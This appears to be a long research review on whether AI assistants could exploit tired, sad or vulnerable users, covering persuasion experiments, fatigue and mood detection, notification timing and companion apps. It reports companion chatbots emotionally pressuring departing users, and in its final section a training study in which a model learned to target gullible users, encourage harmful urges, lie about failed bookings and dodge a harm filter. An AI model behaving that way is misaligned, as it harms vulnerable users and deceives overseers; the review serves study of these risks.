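Dolinski and Szczucka also tried the technique on sales, which is closer to the case of the upgrade. They repeated the parking-ticket scare in Warsaw and, for comparison, stuck the same advertisement on the doors of other cars, where it frightened nobody. A young man then offered each driver a bottle of screenwash for six zloty, about $2. About 7% of the unfrightened drivers bought one, compared with 26% of those who had been frightened. Adding "It's a bargain" raised the figure to 41% among the frightened drivers but had no effect on the others. The seller did not know what the experiment was testing, but he could presumably see where the advertisement was and may have behaved differently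 without meaning to.

The technique has also worked by telephone. Callers claiming to be from the phone company told people they owed a large sum, then said it was a mistake and asked them to move the receiver to the other ear. People who had this scare complied far more often than those who had not. A request made by phone may still be harder to ignore than one made in text.

The effect of relief seems to wear off quickly. Another Polish researcher, Spiewak, frightened and then relieved people inside a university building, but made the request about two minutes later, once they were outside. By then the technique had no effect. A company that scheduled its offers by time of day would almost never catch this moment, but an assistant could easily be present for it. Suppose a user thinks they have lost an evening's work on a job application, and the assistant finds the draft. If its next message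 offered paid backup, the user would still be feeling relieved. But the offer would also be relevant, and the user might be grateful for it, so a sale would not prove that relief had impaired their judgment.

Gratitude also complicates some of the experiments. In *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework* (2017), another study involving Dolinski, a woman asked students whether they had lost a wallet, waited while they checked their pockets, and then asked for help with a university anniversary. These students agreed more often than students who had not had the wallet scare. The scare also increased the number of hours offered by students who disliked uncertainty, but had practically no effect on the hours offered by those who tolerated it well. However, the students may have wanted to help the woman because she seemed to be trying to return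 something valuable. The parking experiments avoid this problem, because nobody had done the drivers a favour.

Dolinski and his collaborators ran almost all the experiments in his review, so the size of the effect is uncertain until other teams have tested it with preregistered methods. The claim is specific enough to test, though, since the effect should disappear after two minutes or after the person does a simple sum.

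### Depression, loneliness and crisis

A student who watches a sad film knows the sadness will soon pass, but depression lasts for weeks or longer and can cause trouble concentrating and making decisions. The distraction experiment by Bless and colleagues suggests that sadness makes people more careful only if they have attention to spare, so people with depression may lack the protection that Forgas describes. But they also often lose interest in things they used to enjoy, which could make them less likely to buy anything. The experiments on mild moods cannot show which effect is larger.

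Loneliness is a different case because an assistant can offer company. A lonely user who pays for longer conversations may be buying what they lack. A study of sad students and water bottles is weak evidence of how much that user would give up for company. Researchers would need to test lonely people with an offer that promises companionship.

Acute distress is even harder to study in the laboratory, because no ethics board would let researchers put people in crisis and then try to sell them something. The students who expected electric shocks were less willing to volunteer to help an orphanage, but volunteering would not have spared them the shocks. Someone who has just learned they are about to lose their home might agree to almost anything that seemed to offer a way out.

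## How well software can detect tiredness and mood in conversation

In the persuasion experiments, researchers knew who was tired or sad because they had kept those people awake or shown them a sad film. An assistant has to infer a user's state from what it receives during the conversation. How well software can do this depends heavily on the signal. Software can barely detect tiredness in an unfamiliar voice, but a language model can judge fairly well whether someone describing their day feels good or bad.

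### The signals and who has them

| Signal | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | Any chat service that knows the user's time zone |
| Session length and pauses between messages | Any chat service |
| Plain statements such as "I'm exhausted" | Any chat service |
| Wording and typing errors | Any chat service |
| Past conversations | Services that store them |
| Typing rhythm | Apps and web pages that record each keystroke |
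| Voice | Services that analyse the sound itself as well as the words |
| Facial expression | Services with access to a camera |
| Calendar and sleep tracker | Services the user has connected to them |

Time of day predicts how sleepy people are on average. In *Temporal dynamics of subjective sleepiness* (2022), 208 adults rated how sleepy they felt in the evening and morning. Their sleepiness generally rose from evening to night and was highest early in the morning. An assistant can adjust this average pattern to a particular user if past conversations show when that person normally starts and stops writing.

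Session length is harder to interpret. A three-hour session on a job application suggests hard work, but the user may have spent two of those hours watching television with the chat window open.

Cameras can pick up reactions that users never type. In *Aura*, Schuchert and Holz (2026) used a webcam to estimate whether each of 20 people was engaged, confused, frustrated or bored while a chatbot was answering, so that it could change its explanation partway through. They treat facial expressions as noisy evidence of what someone feels. The method also requires users to leave their cameras on.

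### Typing speed

Search engines provide the largest body of evidence on typing and sleep. In *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing*, Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues (2017) linked the Bing searches of 31,793 consenting Americans to sleep data from their Microsoft wristbands. Bing suggests completions as the user types, so nearly every keystroke sends a request to its servers. The gaps between these requests, which averaged 225 milliseconds, show how fast the person types.

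Typing speed varied by up to 31% over the day. People who usually slept early were slowest at about 4 a.m., and people who usually slept late were slowest between 6 and 7 a.m. Althoff and colleagues estimated that keystroke times varied by about 18% with the hour, 19% with the time since waking and only 5% with the length of the previous night's sleep. After two nights in a row with less than six hours in bed, people typed 4.8% more slowly than after two longer nights. Spelling mistakes and backspace use are less frequent than keystrokes, so they gave similar but noisier results.

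These figures are averages over millions of keystrokes, and they do not show how often software could correctly identify a tired person on a given night. A slowdown of 4.8% is about 11 milliseconds per keystroke. If the gaps between one person's keystrokes have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, about 400 keystrokes would be enough to measure that person's average to within 10 milliseconds. An assistant with a record of the user's normal speed could therefore start to detect the slowdown after a long paragraph. But it could not distinguish lack of sleep from a different keyboard or more careful word choice. Althoff and colleagues excluded mobile devices because people type on them so differently.

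### Sleepiness in the voice

Interspeech, a conference on speech research, has run two contests in detecting sleepiness. Martin, Rouas and colleagues review both in *How to Design a Relevant Corpus for Sleepiness Detection Through Voice?* (2021). In 2011, teams sorted recordings of 99 German speakers into sleepy and not sleepy. The best system averaged 71.7% accuracy across the two groups, where guessing would give 50%. The organisers' own system had already reached 70.3%.

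Systems entered in the 2019 contest had to predict a sleepiness score instead of a yes or no. *Deep Neural Baselines for Computational Paralinguistics* (2019) describes the recordings as clips of about four seconds from 915 people speaking between 6 p.m. and midnight. Each clip's true score was the average of the speaker's own rating and observers' ratings, on a nine-point scale from extremely alert to fighting sleep. *A Novel Fusion of Attention and Sequence to Sequence Autoencoders* (Amiriparian, Winokurow and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winning system's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the true ones, compared with 0.34 for the organisers' system. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the true scores.

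Trained human listeners did much better than the software, with a correlation of 0.72 on a sample of 99 clips. Martin and colleagues take this as evidence that the voice reveals sleepiness and that the software did poorly because of the recordings. Each speaker contributed many clips but was in a similar state in most of them, so software could learn to recognise the speaker instead of the sleepiness. However, the comparison favours the listeners because two observers had helped to set the true scores, so the listeners may partly have been agreeing with other listeners about who sounds sleepy.

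The best evidence on how much it helps to know a particular user comes from a laboratory study in which researchers controlled participants' sleep. In *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 women reading aloud from *The Count of Monte Cristo*, first after a normal night and then after two nights of at most three hours' sleep. Software then classified each 15-second clip as coming from before or after the short nights.

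| What the software had learned from | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Other women only | 56% |
| All the women together, including the one it was judging | 77% |
| Only the woman it was judging | 86% |

After short sleep, some women sounded flatter and others more animated. A rule learned from one group of people can therefore fail completely on someone outside that group, which helps explain the 56% figure.

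Accuracy would probably be lower than 86% in everyday use. The software's training and test clips came from the same six reading sessions, recorded with the same microphone in the same room. The software could also distinguish fairly well between two sessions in which the woman's sleep had been the same, so part of its success came from ordinary differences between recordings. It also needed examples of each woman both rested and short of sleep. An assistant has plenty of recordings of a regular user, but it can't identify the ones from tired evenings unless the user says so or shares data from a sleep tracker.

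In *Predicting subjective sleepiness during auditory cognitive testing using voice signaling analysis*, Te, Boland and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings of 16 older people with a history of insomnia taking memory tests on their phones outside the laboratory. The participants took longer to start speaking when they felt sleepier. A model predicted their sleepiness ratings with an F1 score of 0.80, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, but it also used their caffeine intake and their own ratings of their mood and mental sharpness. If an assistant had to ask users for this information, it could simply ask whether they were tired instead.

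### Mood and depression in text

Language models detect mood better than any of these systems detect sleepiness. For *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a companion on Claude Opus 4.8, which 19 adults used for two weeks. In 1,093 sessions, people described something that had happened to them and rated their own feelings on nine-point scales, without seeing the model's estimates. The model's estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant people felt correlated at 0.68 with their own ratings. The correlation was 0.64 for the same model without the researchers' instructions on how to reason about emotions, and 0.32 for a method that looked up words in a list. Any service with a good language model can therefore get most of this accuracy without such instructions.

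Estimates of arousal (how calm or worked up a person feels) had a correlation of only 0.24. Tiredness is more closely related to arousal than to pleasantness, so an assistant like this would probably detect that the job application was going badly before it detected that the user was tired.

The participants also made the task easier by talking about their feelings. A user who asks for a shorter cover letter gives the model much less evidence of how they feel. The companion's errors did not reliably shrink over the two weeks, even though it kept notes on each person, including its own past mistakes. One reason may be that people wrote about 3% less each day. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, by Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), a longer paper on the same trial, also reports that the companion sometimes failed to retain users' corrections.

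Depression lasts much longer than a passing low mood, but attempts to detect it show what software can learn by asking questions. The 2025 edition of eRisk, a yearly contest in detecting mental health problems from text, included a task in which chatbots interviewed twelve simulated people. The organisers built these personas by training language models on the writings of real users (Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues, 2025, *DS@GT at eRisk 2025*). Each team had to estimate a persona's score on a standard depression questionnaire, place it in one of four bands from minimal to severe, and name up to four main symptoms.

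The winning team used two copies of a small open model, one to hold the conversation and one to keep score. Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*, report that its best attempt put eight of the twelve personas in the right band. With so few personas, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The team did worse at identifying symptoms, which included tiredness, loss of energy and changes in sleep. Its best score was 29%, and no other team beat it. A simulated person may also reveal more or less than a real one, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on actual users.

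Another eRisk task used real people's posts on Reddit. The best team found 94% of the depressed users, and 77% of the users it flagged were depressed. Marmol-Romero and colleagues found all of the depressed users, but at most 24% of their flags were correct. Miyaguchi and colleagues also found all of them, but only 11% of their flags were correct. About 11% of the users in the data were depressed, so flagging everyone would have worked about as well. Miyaguchi and colleagues also checked whether depressed users posted more often late at night and found that, if anything, the other users did.

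### Signs of mental effort

A tired user might ask the same question twice or fail to follow an answer. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for repeated prompts and requests for clarification in more than 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health. Both were more common when people were researching or comparing options than when they were looking up a simple fact, and both varied with the length and vocabulary of the chatbot's answers. A rephrased question by itself therefore doesn't show whether the user is tired or the answer was confusing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mental load directly.

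*Pingquanqi (平权器)* (Wang, 2026) describes software that would protect users by estimating their mental load and emotional state from the conversation alone. The load score would rise with longer messages, slower replies and phrases such as "let me rephrase", and a high score would make the assistant simplify its answers. As evidence that this can work, the paper cites a system that measured mental load by tracking people's eyes with special hardware, which does not show that text is enough. The paper claims "sufficient" accuracy without testing it and leaves the thresholds to future studies.

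Warnings about exploitation sometimes rest on the same assumption. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, illustrates the danger with a short film in which virtual waiters read a family's expressions through smart glasses and sell each member more food. The film is fictional, and a real system of this kind would be subject to the error rates described above.

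### Why most flagged users would not be tired

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when the state it detects is uncommon. Suppose 10% of sessions involve a tired user, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. In 1,000 sessions, it would correctly flag 80 of the 100 with a tired user and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 flagged sessions, or about 31%, would involve a tired user.

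The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of tired users flagged ÷ share of other users flagged)

The odds before the flag are 1 to 9, and the detector multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. That makes 4 to 9, which is 31% again. This imaginary detector is better than the winner of the 2011 speech contest. If each detector below is equally accurate on tired and rested users, its flags would be correct this often:

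| Detector | Accuracy | Flagged sessions with a tired user |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, unfamiliar speaker (Thoret and colleagues) | 56% | 12% |
| Voice, winner of the 2011 contest | 72% | 22% |
| The example | 80% | 31% |
| Voice, trained on that speaker (Thoret and colleagues) | 86% | 41% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more tired users. If the detector in the example caught every tired user, 36% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 80% but raised half as many false alarms, 47% of its flags would be correct. A user's own baseline is useful mainly because it reduces false alarms. Someone who always types slowly looks tired compared with the average user, but not compared with their own typing last week.

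A user's plain statement that they are tired is even stronger evidence. Suppose that 10% of users are tired, and that 20% of tired users say something like "I'm exhausted", while 1% of other users say it as a joke or about something else. The statement multiplies the odds that a user is tired by 20, so 69% of the users who say it are tired. A seller relying on such statements would miss the other 80% of tired users, but doesn't need to find them all, and an assistant can prompt the statement by asking how the evening is going.

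The detector's flags are more likely to be correct at hours when more users are tired. If half of the users at 1 a.m. are tired, 80% of the detector's flags at that hour are correct. This holds only if the detector does not already use the time of day, because otherwise the calculation counts it twice.

### Tired users and persuadable users

All of these accuracy figures measure how well software detects a state, but a seller wants to know whether the person is now easier to persuade. Someone can be in the detected state without being easier to persuade. Thoret and colleagues note that when researchers control exactly how much people sleep, stable differences between individuals can account for up to 90% of the variation in how well they perform. Two users who are equally short of sleep may therefore be impaired to very different degrees. A low mood may even make someone harder to persuade.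 In the experiments by Bless and colleagues, sad students were harder to persuade with weak arguments, so an assistant that detected mood perfectly but had a poor offer would do better to avoid sad users.

In an experiment by Frenda and colleagues, students who rated themselves as very sleepy were much more likely to sign a false confession. This is the closest link between a simple signal and compliance, but most of the sleepiest students had presumably been awake all night. They also reported their sleepiness on a questionnaire, so nobody had to detect it in conversation.

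None of the detection studies above tested whether the software's output predicted how much a message would change someone's mind or behaviour. Quan and colleagues came closest by asking some users whether they had followed the companion's advice. In 24 of 44 answers, people said they had tried it and it had helped. Whether they followed it depended largely on practical matters such as having time for a walk. Because everyone received advice, the study had no comparison group to show how much the advice had changed what people did.

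Measuring persuadability requires such a comparison. Suppose a company randomly shows some users a sales pitch for the upgrade and others a plain notice that it exists:

| | Bought after the notice | Bought after the pitch | Difference made by the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users flagged as tired | 11% | 12% | 1 point |
| Other users | 4% | 8% | 4 points |

In this invented example, the flagged users buy more often but are harder to persuade. They may need the upgrade more because they work late. Software trained only on past sales would wrongly pick them as the best targets for the pitch.

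A company that ran this experiment could also do without a tiredness detector. It could train software to predict directly, from the conversation and the hour, which users the pitch would sway. If tiredness affected users' responses, the software would pick up its signs even if nobody had labelled any users as tired. The error rates of today's sleepiness detectors therefore do not limit how well an assistant could time the pitch.

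## What deployed systems do with timing

Companies already use software to decide when to contact people, mostly through phone notifications. The systems that Kuaishou and Meta have described learn when each person tends to be active but do not try to measure tiredness or mood. The clearest evidence of software pressing people at an awkward moment comes from companion apps, which often respond with emotional pressure when a user says goodbye.

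### Notifications

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TIM*, describe how the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou times its notifications. Their software divides the day into slots and predicts how likely a user is to click on a notification in each one. It bases the prediction on what that person did at the same hour on earlier days, such as which notifications they clicked and how many videos they watched, and it distinguishes working days from days off. Each user has a daily quota of notifications. Sending them all in the best slot would annoy people, so the software spreads them out in proportion to the predicted click rates:

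notifications in a slot = daily quota × (click rate in that slot ÷ sum of the click rates in all slots)

Suppose the quota is six notifications a day and the predicted click rates are 2% in the morning, 4% in the afternoon and 6% in the evening. The user gets one notification in the morning, two in the afternoon and three in the evening. That produces 0.28 clicks a day on average, 17% more than the 0.24 produced by sending two at each time.

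The real gain was much smaller. Yang and colleagues randomly assigned users to evenly spaced notifications, a schedule based on everyone's average habits, or a personal schedule. Compared with even spacing, the personal schedule raised the click rate by 1.2% (for example, from 5% to 5.06%) and the number of people using the app each day by 0.1%. It did not reliably change how long people watched. Under the formula, a 1.2% gain means either that a typical user's click rate varies by only about 11% around its average over the day, or that the software predicts that variation imperfectly.

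Meta runs a similar system for billions of people, described in *Personalized Execution Time Optimization for Billion-Scale Scheduled Jobs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The system scores every hour of the coming day for each user and picks the best one, then rules out the neighbouring hours and picks again until it has enough hours. In randomised tests, this raised engagement per message by about 8% for push notifications and 3% for text messages, compared with a simpler rule that used each person's busiest hours in the past. The gain over a random hour is probably larger. Email showed no measurable gain, which Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute to people reading it in batches at times they choose.

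Meta's system records every hour in one server's time zone and does not need the user's local time. A person's active hours show up earlier or later depending on where they live. The system could therefore learn to contact someone at 1 a.m. local time without representing that hour as late. But it schedules promotional notifications a day ahead, so it cannot adjust them to how someone's evening is going.

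A high click rate at 9 p.m. may mean only that the person is already using their phone. In Meta's tests with text messages, a model trained to predict when people would use the app did at least as well as one trained to predict when they would click, which suggests that being active matters a lot. An assistant mid-conversation already has the user's attention, so it has much less to gain from knowing when they are active. The gains from timing notifications are therefore a poor guide to what an assistant would gain by waiting until a user is tired.

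Duolingo's practice reminders are probably the best-known example of notifications chosen by machine learning, but the published algorithm chooses the message rather than the hour. Duolingo explains on its blog that it uses a bandit algorithm, which tries several pre-written reminders and gradually favours those that most often lead to a completed lesson. Duolingo's engineers first analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and found that people tire of seeing the same message, so they made the algorithm avoid recent ones. The same method would work for choosing the hours that produce the most sales.

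### Health apps that randomise their messages

Health researchers use micro-randomised trials to measure the effects of messages. Each time a message could be sent, software decides at random whether to send it, and the researchers compare what people do afterwards in each case. Because each person may be randomised hundreds of times, rather than once as in an ordinary trial, the researchers can test whether a message works better at some moments than at others. Auditors could use the same design on an assistant.

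Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues (2018), in *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, ran an 89-day trial with 1,255 users of a workplace well-being app. The software picked one of six times between 8:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. and sent either a health message or nothing, with equal probability. People were 3.9% more likely to record their habits and feelings in the app over the next 24 hours if they got a message. The increase was 8.7% at weekends and 2.5% on weekdays, but that difference could have been due to chance. Messages worked best at 12:30 p.m. at weekends, which offers little support for the idea that tired people respond most. However, that comparison was exploratory, and the software sent no messages late at night.

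Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, deliberately sends its daily reminder at a risky hour to protect users. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020) explain in their trial plan, *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*, that they moved the reminder from 11 a.m. to the evening, when users may be more likely to drink too much and also have time to use the app.

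*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a trial in which the app randomly sent 350 users either a message or nothing at 8 p.m. each evening. A message made them 3.5 times as likely to open the app within the next hour. People who got messages did not keep using the app for reliably longer than a separate group who got none, but recruitment fell far short of the target, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Because the randomised messages all went out at 8 p.m., the trial also cannot show whether that hour works better than another.

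The most direct evidence about a person's state comes from a trial reported in *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (2020). It involved 1,565 doctors in their first year of training, a job with long hours and high rates of depression. Each week, NeCamp, Sen and colleagues randomly assigned each doctor to receive messages about mood, activity or sleep, or no messages. One tip suggested that the doctors treat themselves to a favourite meal.

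The messages improved mood after weeks of low mood and seemed to worsen it after weeks of high mood. For each point lower a doctor's average mood had been the week before, the messages' effect on mood was about 0.05 points more positive. Similarly, messages about sleep helped people sleep longer after a week of little sleep but appeared to shorten their sleep after a week of long sleep. The tendency of low moods and short nights to improve without help cannot explain these results, because the comparison was with similar weeks in which nobody got a message.

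The effect of a message can therefore depend on how someone has been feeling or sleeping. But the effect on mood was small, and mood and sleep were averaged over a week rather than measured on a single bad evening. The messages also offered help, which people have more reason to use when they are low or short of sleep, whereas being in that state gives them no inherent reason to accept a sales offer.

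Getting people to open an app is also easier than changing what they do outside it. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (2026), a trial in people with high blood pressure, found that tailored notifications increased use of the app but did not make people exercise more or eat less salt in the short term. The trial's conclusion leaves open whether using the app more helped in the longer run.

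Systems can fail to detect the right moment. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) gave 38 smokers a chest strap and wrist sensors meant to detect bad moods and smoking, so that an app could respond with a mindfulness exercise or an encouraging message. Despite extensive testing beforehand, the system did not detect either as planned, so the researchers had to study the moments when people were calm or not smoking instead.

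### Assistants that speak first

Proactive assistants, which can act or start a conversation without being asked, are now consumer products. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October 2026. An agent like this can contact someone at 1 a.m. and complete a purchase before they go to bed.

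Most research on when assistants should speak tries to make them less annoying. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 people held group chats about research or travel plans, then wrote messages that an assistant could usefully have added and marked where each one belonged. When 15 language models had to decide turn by turn whether to speak, they picked a spot that someone in the group considered ideal only 19% of the time and spoke too early for everyone in the group 46% of the time. When they could read the whole conversation before choosing, they picked an ideal spot 58% of the time.

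Under the turn-by-turn rules, the best model scored 33% and people who had not taken part in the chats scored 24%, so the task is hard for humans too. About 93% of the models' written justifications for speaking relied only on the message's relevance, and roughly one in 700 addressed whether to wait for a better moment. This suggests that models don't often plan their timing unprompted. But these models had nothing to sell, and they were choosing between turns of a conversation, not times of day.

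An assistant can decide when to speak without using a language model. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate program to monitor a user's activity, such as opening files and switching between applications. The program takes about 11 milliseconds to process each event and calls the language model only when help seems worthwhile. It can run on an ordinary laptop, and it was trained partly on records of which suggestions people had accepted. If an assistant built this way began to target tired users, the language model's reasoning might not show it, because a different program would have chosen the moment.

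A survey experiment came closer to timing help by a person's mental state. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered general-knowledge questions while a system measured their mouse movements and skin conductance. The system learned each person's normal pattern and offered a language model's explanation when they seemed to be struggling. For comparison, the same people got help at random moments and at deliberately wrong ones. Well-timed help raised accuracy from 41% to 62%, and people accepted it more often than badly timed help.

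The system could therefore find moments when people were more likely to say yes. Their judgment was not necessarily worse then, because someone stuck on a question has a good reason to accept an explanation. But a company could use the same signal to decide when to offer a paid upgrade.

Bad timing also hurts the company. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that people lose trust in assistants that interrupt at the wrong time and often switch off the feature. They trained an assistant on conversations with simulated people and let it adapt to each real user's feedback, including feedback about when to speak. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction and trust rose as it adapted. Such an assistant could learn to keep quiet after 11 p.m. if a user disliked late messages, but it would not protect a user who welcomed them.

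### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors studied what happens when users try to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share passed 50% among some of the longest conversations.

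The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, a language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. They counted 59% of replies on PolyBuzz as manipulative, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for these five apps. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

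Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. Its business model may explain the difference, but one app is not enough to tell. The study also could not establish whether developers had asked for the manipulative replies or the models had learned them in training.

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. It replied with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps, and participants could leave at any time. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

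| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

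The reported increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages after the hint. It is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a polite farewell. In absolute terms, the hint kept people about 80 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with users sending an angry reply and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. Participants reported these feelings afterwards, so the evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence that the messages worked. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

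These apps respond to an event in the conversation, which is much easier to detect than tiredness. The researchers found farewells simply by searching for 60 expressions such as "gtg". But the experiments cannot show whether a goodbye is a better moment for pressure than any other, because everyone got the reply at the same point, just after saying goodbye, and only the wording differed.

These results also provide little evidence about fatigue. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, but ten extra minutes would hardly tire anyone. In everyday use, the hint could easily reach people when they are tired, since they often say goodbye because they are going to bed. A chatbot that answers "goodnight" with a hint at a secret would keep a tired person up without detecting their fatigue.

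### Advertisers and low moments

Advertisers were interested in people's low moments well before capable chatbots existed. In October 2013, the media agency PHD published a survey about when American women feel least attractive. Monday ranked worst, and PHD advised beauty brands to "concentrate media during prime vulnerability moments". The survey asked women how they felt about their looks but did not test whether they bought more on Mondays.

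In May 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked document that Facebook staff had prepared for an advertiser. The newspaper said the document described how Facebook could tell when teenagers and young adults felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious", and when they needed a confidence boost. Facebook confirmed that the research existed and had not gone through its usual review. But it said that the data were anonymous and aggregated, that nobody had used them to target advertisements, and that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state.

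Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, contradicted this before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that the company had told advertisers when teenagers felt worthless, and that it had treated a girl deleting a selfie as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta called her testimony false. The leaked document is good evidence that staff saw emotional timing as a selling point, but whether Facebook ever delivered such advertisements remains disputed. Nothing in the public record of either case shows how much more people bought.

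### Breaks, limits and opt-outs

Some companies use the same signals to protect people. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest a break during long sessions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Both use a long session as a sign that someone may need to stop. Session length is a poor measure of tiredness, but this matters less for a reminder than for a sales offer, because a rested user can ignore an unneeded reminder.

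Limits on advertising mostly depend on the subject of the conversation. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said they would not appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. This rule protects a user who writes about depression, but not one who is too tired to think clearly after five hours on a job application, because the topic is not sensitive.

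*When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assistants consider what a situation means to the user, for example that someone listening to music on the bus is unwinding after a stressful day at work. Under its design principles, an assistant should hold back at the wrong moment and let users postpone or refuse any suggestion. LG Electronics sponsored the work. Nobody has yet tested the principles in a working assistant.

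Notification systems have a cruder safeguard. Meta tracks how many people opt out or turn off notifications, and Liu and colleagues say that a rise in either would block a new version, however much it raised engagement. This catches timing that people notice and resent. The companion experiments suggest it would miss a hint at one more thing to say, which kept people longest but, unlike begging and grabbing, did not make them want to quit the app.

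## Training experiments on whether models learn to target susceptible users

Training can teach an assistant to target tired users with offers even if the developer never thought about tiredness. Suppose a developer gives a model one point whenever a user buys the paid upgrade and subtracts an eighth of a point whenever a user refuses, because unwanted offers annoy people. Suppose also that 10% of rested users and 12% of tired users accept, which is about the largest difference consistent with the Swedish nurses' records.

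average reward per offer = share who accept − (share who refuse × 0.125)

An offer to a rested user loses 0.0125 points on average, and an offer to a tired user gains 0.01. At first the model makes offers more or less at random. Training then makes behavior that earned points more likely and behavior that lost points less likely. If the conversation contains signs that the user is tired, such as the hour or a remark like "I'm exhausted", the model gradually learns to make offers only when those signs appear, even if it has no plan to exploit anyone.

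The model would learn to target tired users only if the penalty for a refusal were between about 0.11 and 0.14 points. Below that range, it would learn to make offers to everybody, and above it, to nobody. The range is narrow because tiredness has a small effect, and a larger effect would widen it.

### Simulated users who could be gamed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) first showed that a model can learn to target susceptible users, though the users differed in character rather than tiredness. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the replies that users liked and away from those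 they disliked, then repeated the process with new conversations.

| Conversation | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Later replies, if the user took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
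| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times as large, learned it too.

In these first runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would approve of a chatbot that talked them out of taking drugs. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Users in one group had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges. Users in the other group seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to give them that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

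The model could tell the 2% apart from the other users, so being rare did not protect them. If it couldn't, it would have had to encourage everybody to encourage them, and it would have lost the approval of the other 98%.

The researchers built the link between a user's background and their feedback into the simulation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model will learn such a link during training if it exists, but it doesn't show how common the link is among real people.

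### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. First, they mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy chats, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data.

They then had another model read the conversations and discard the harmful ones before training. This often helped. But in the booking chats, the filter caught lies much more easily than discouraging remarks. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

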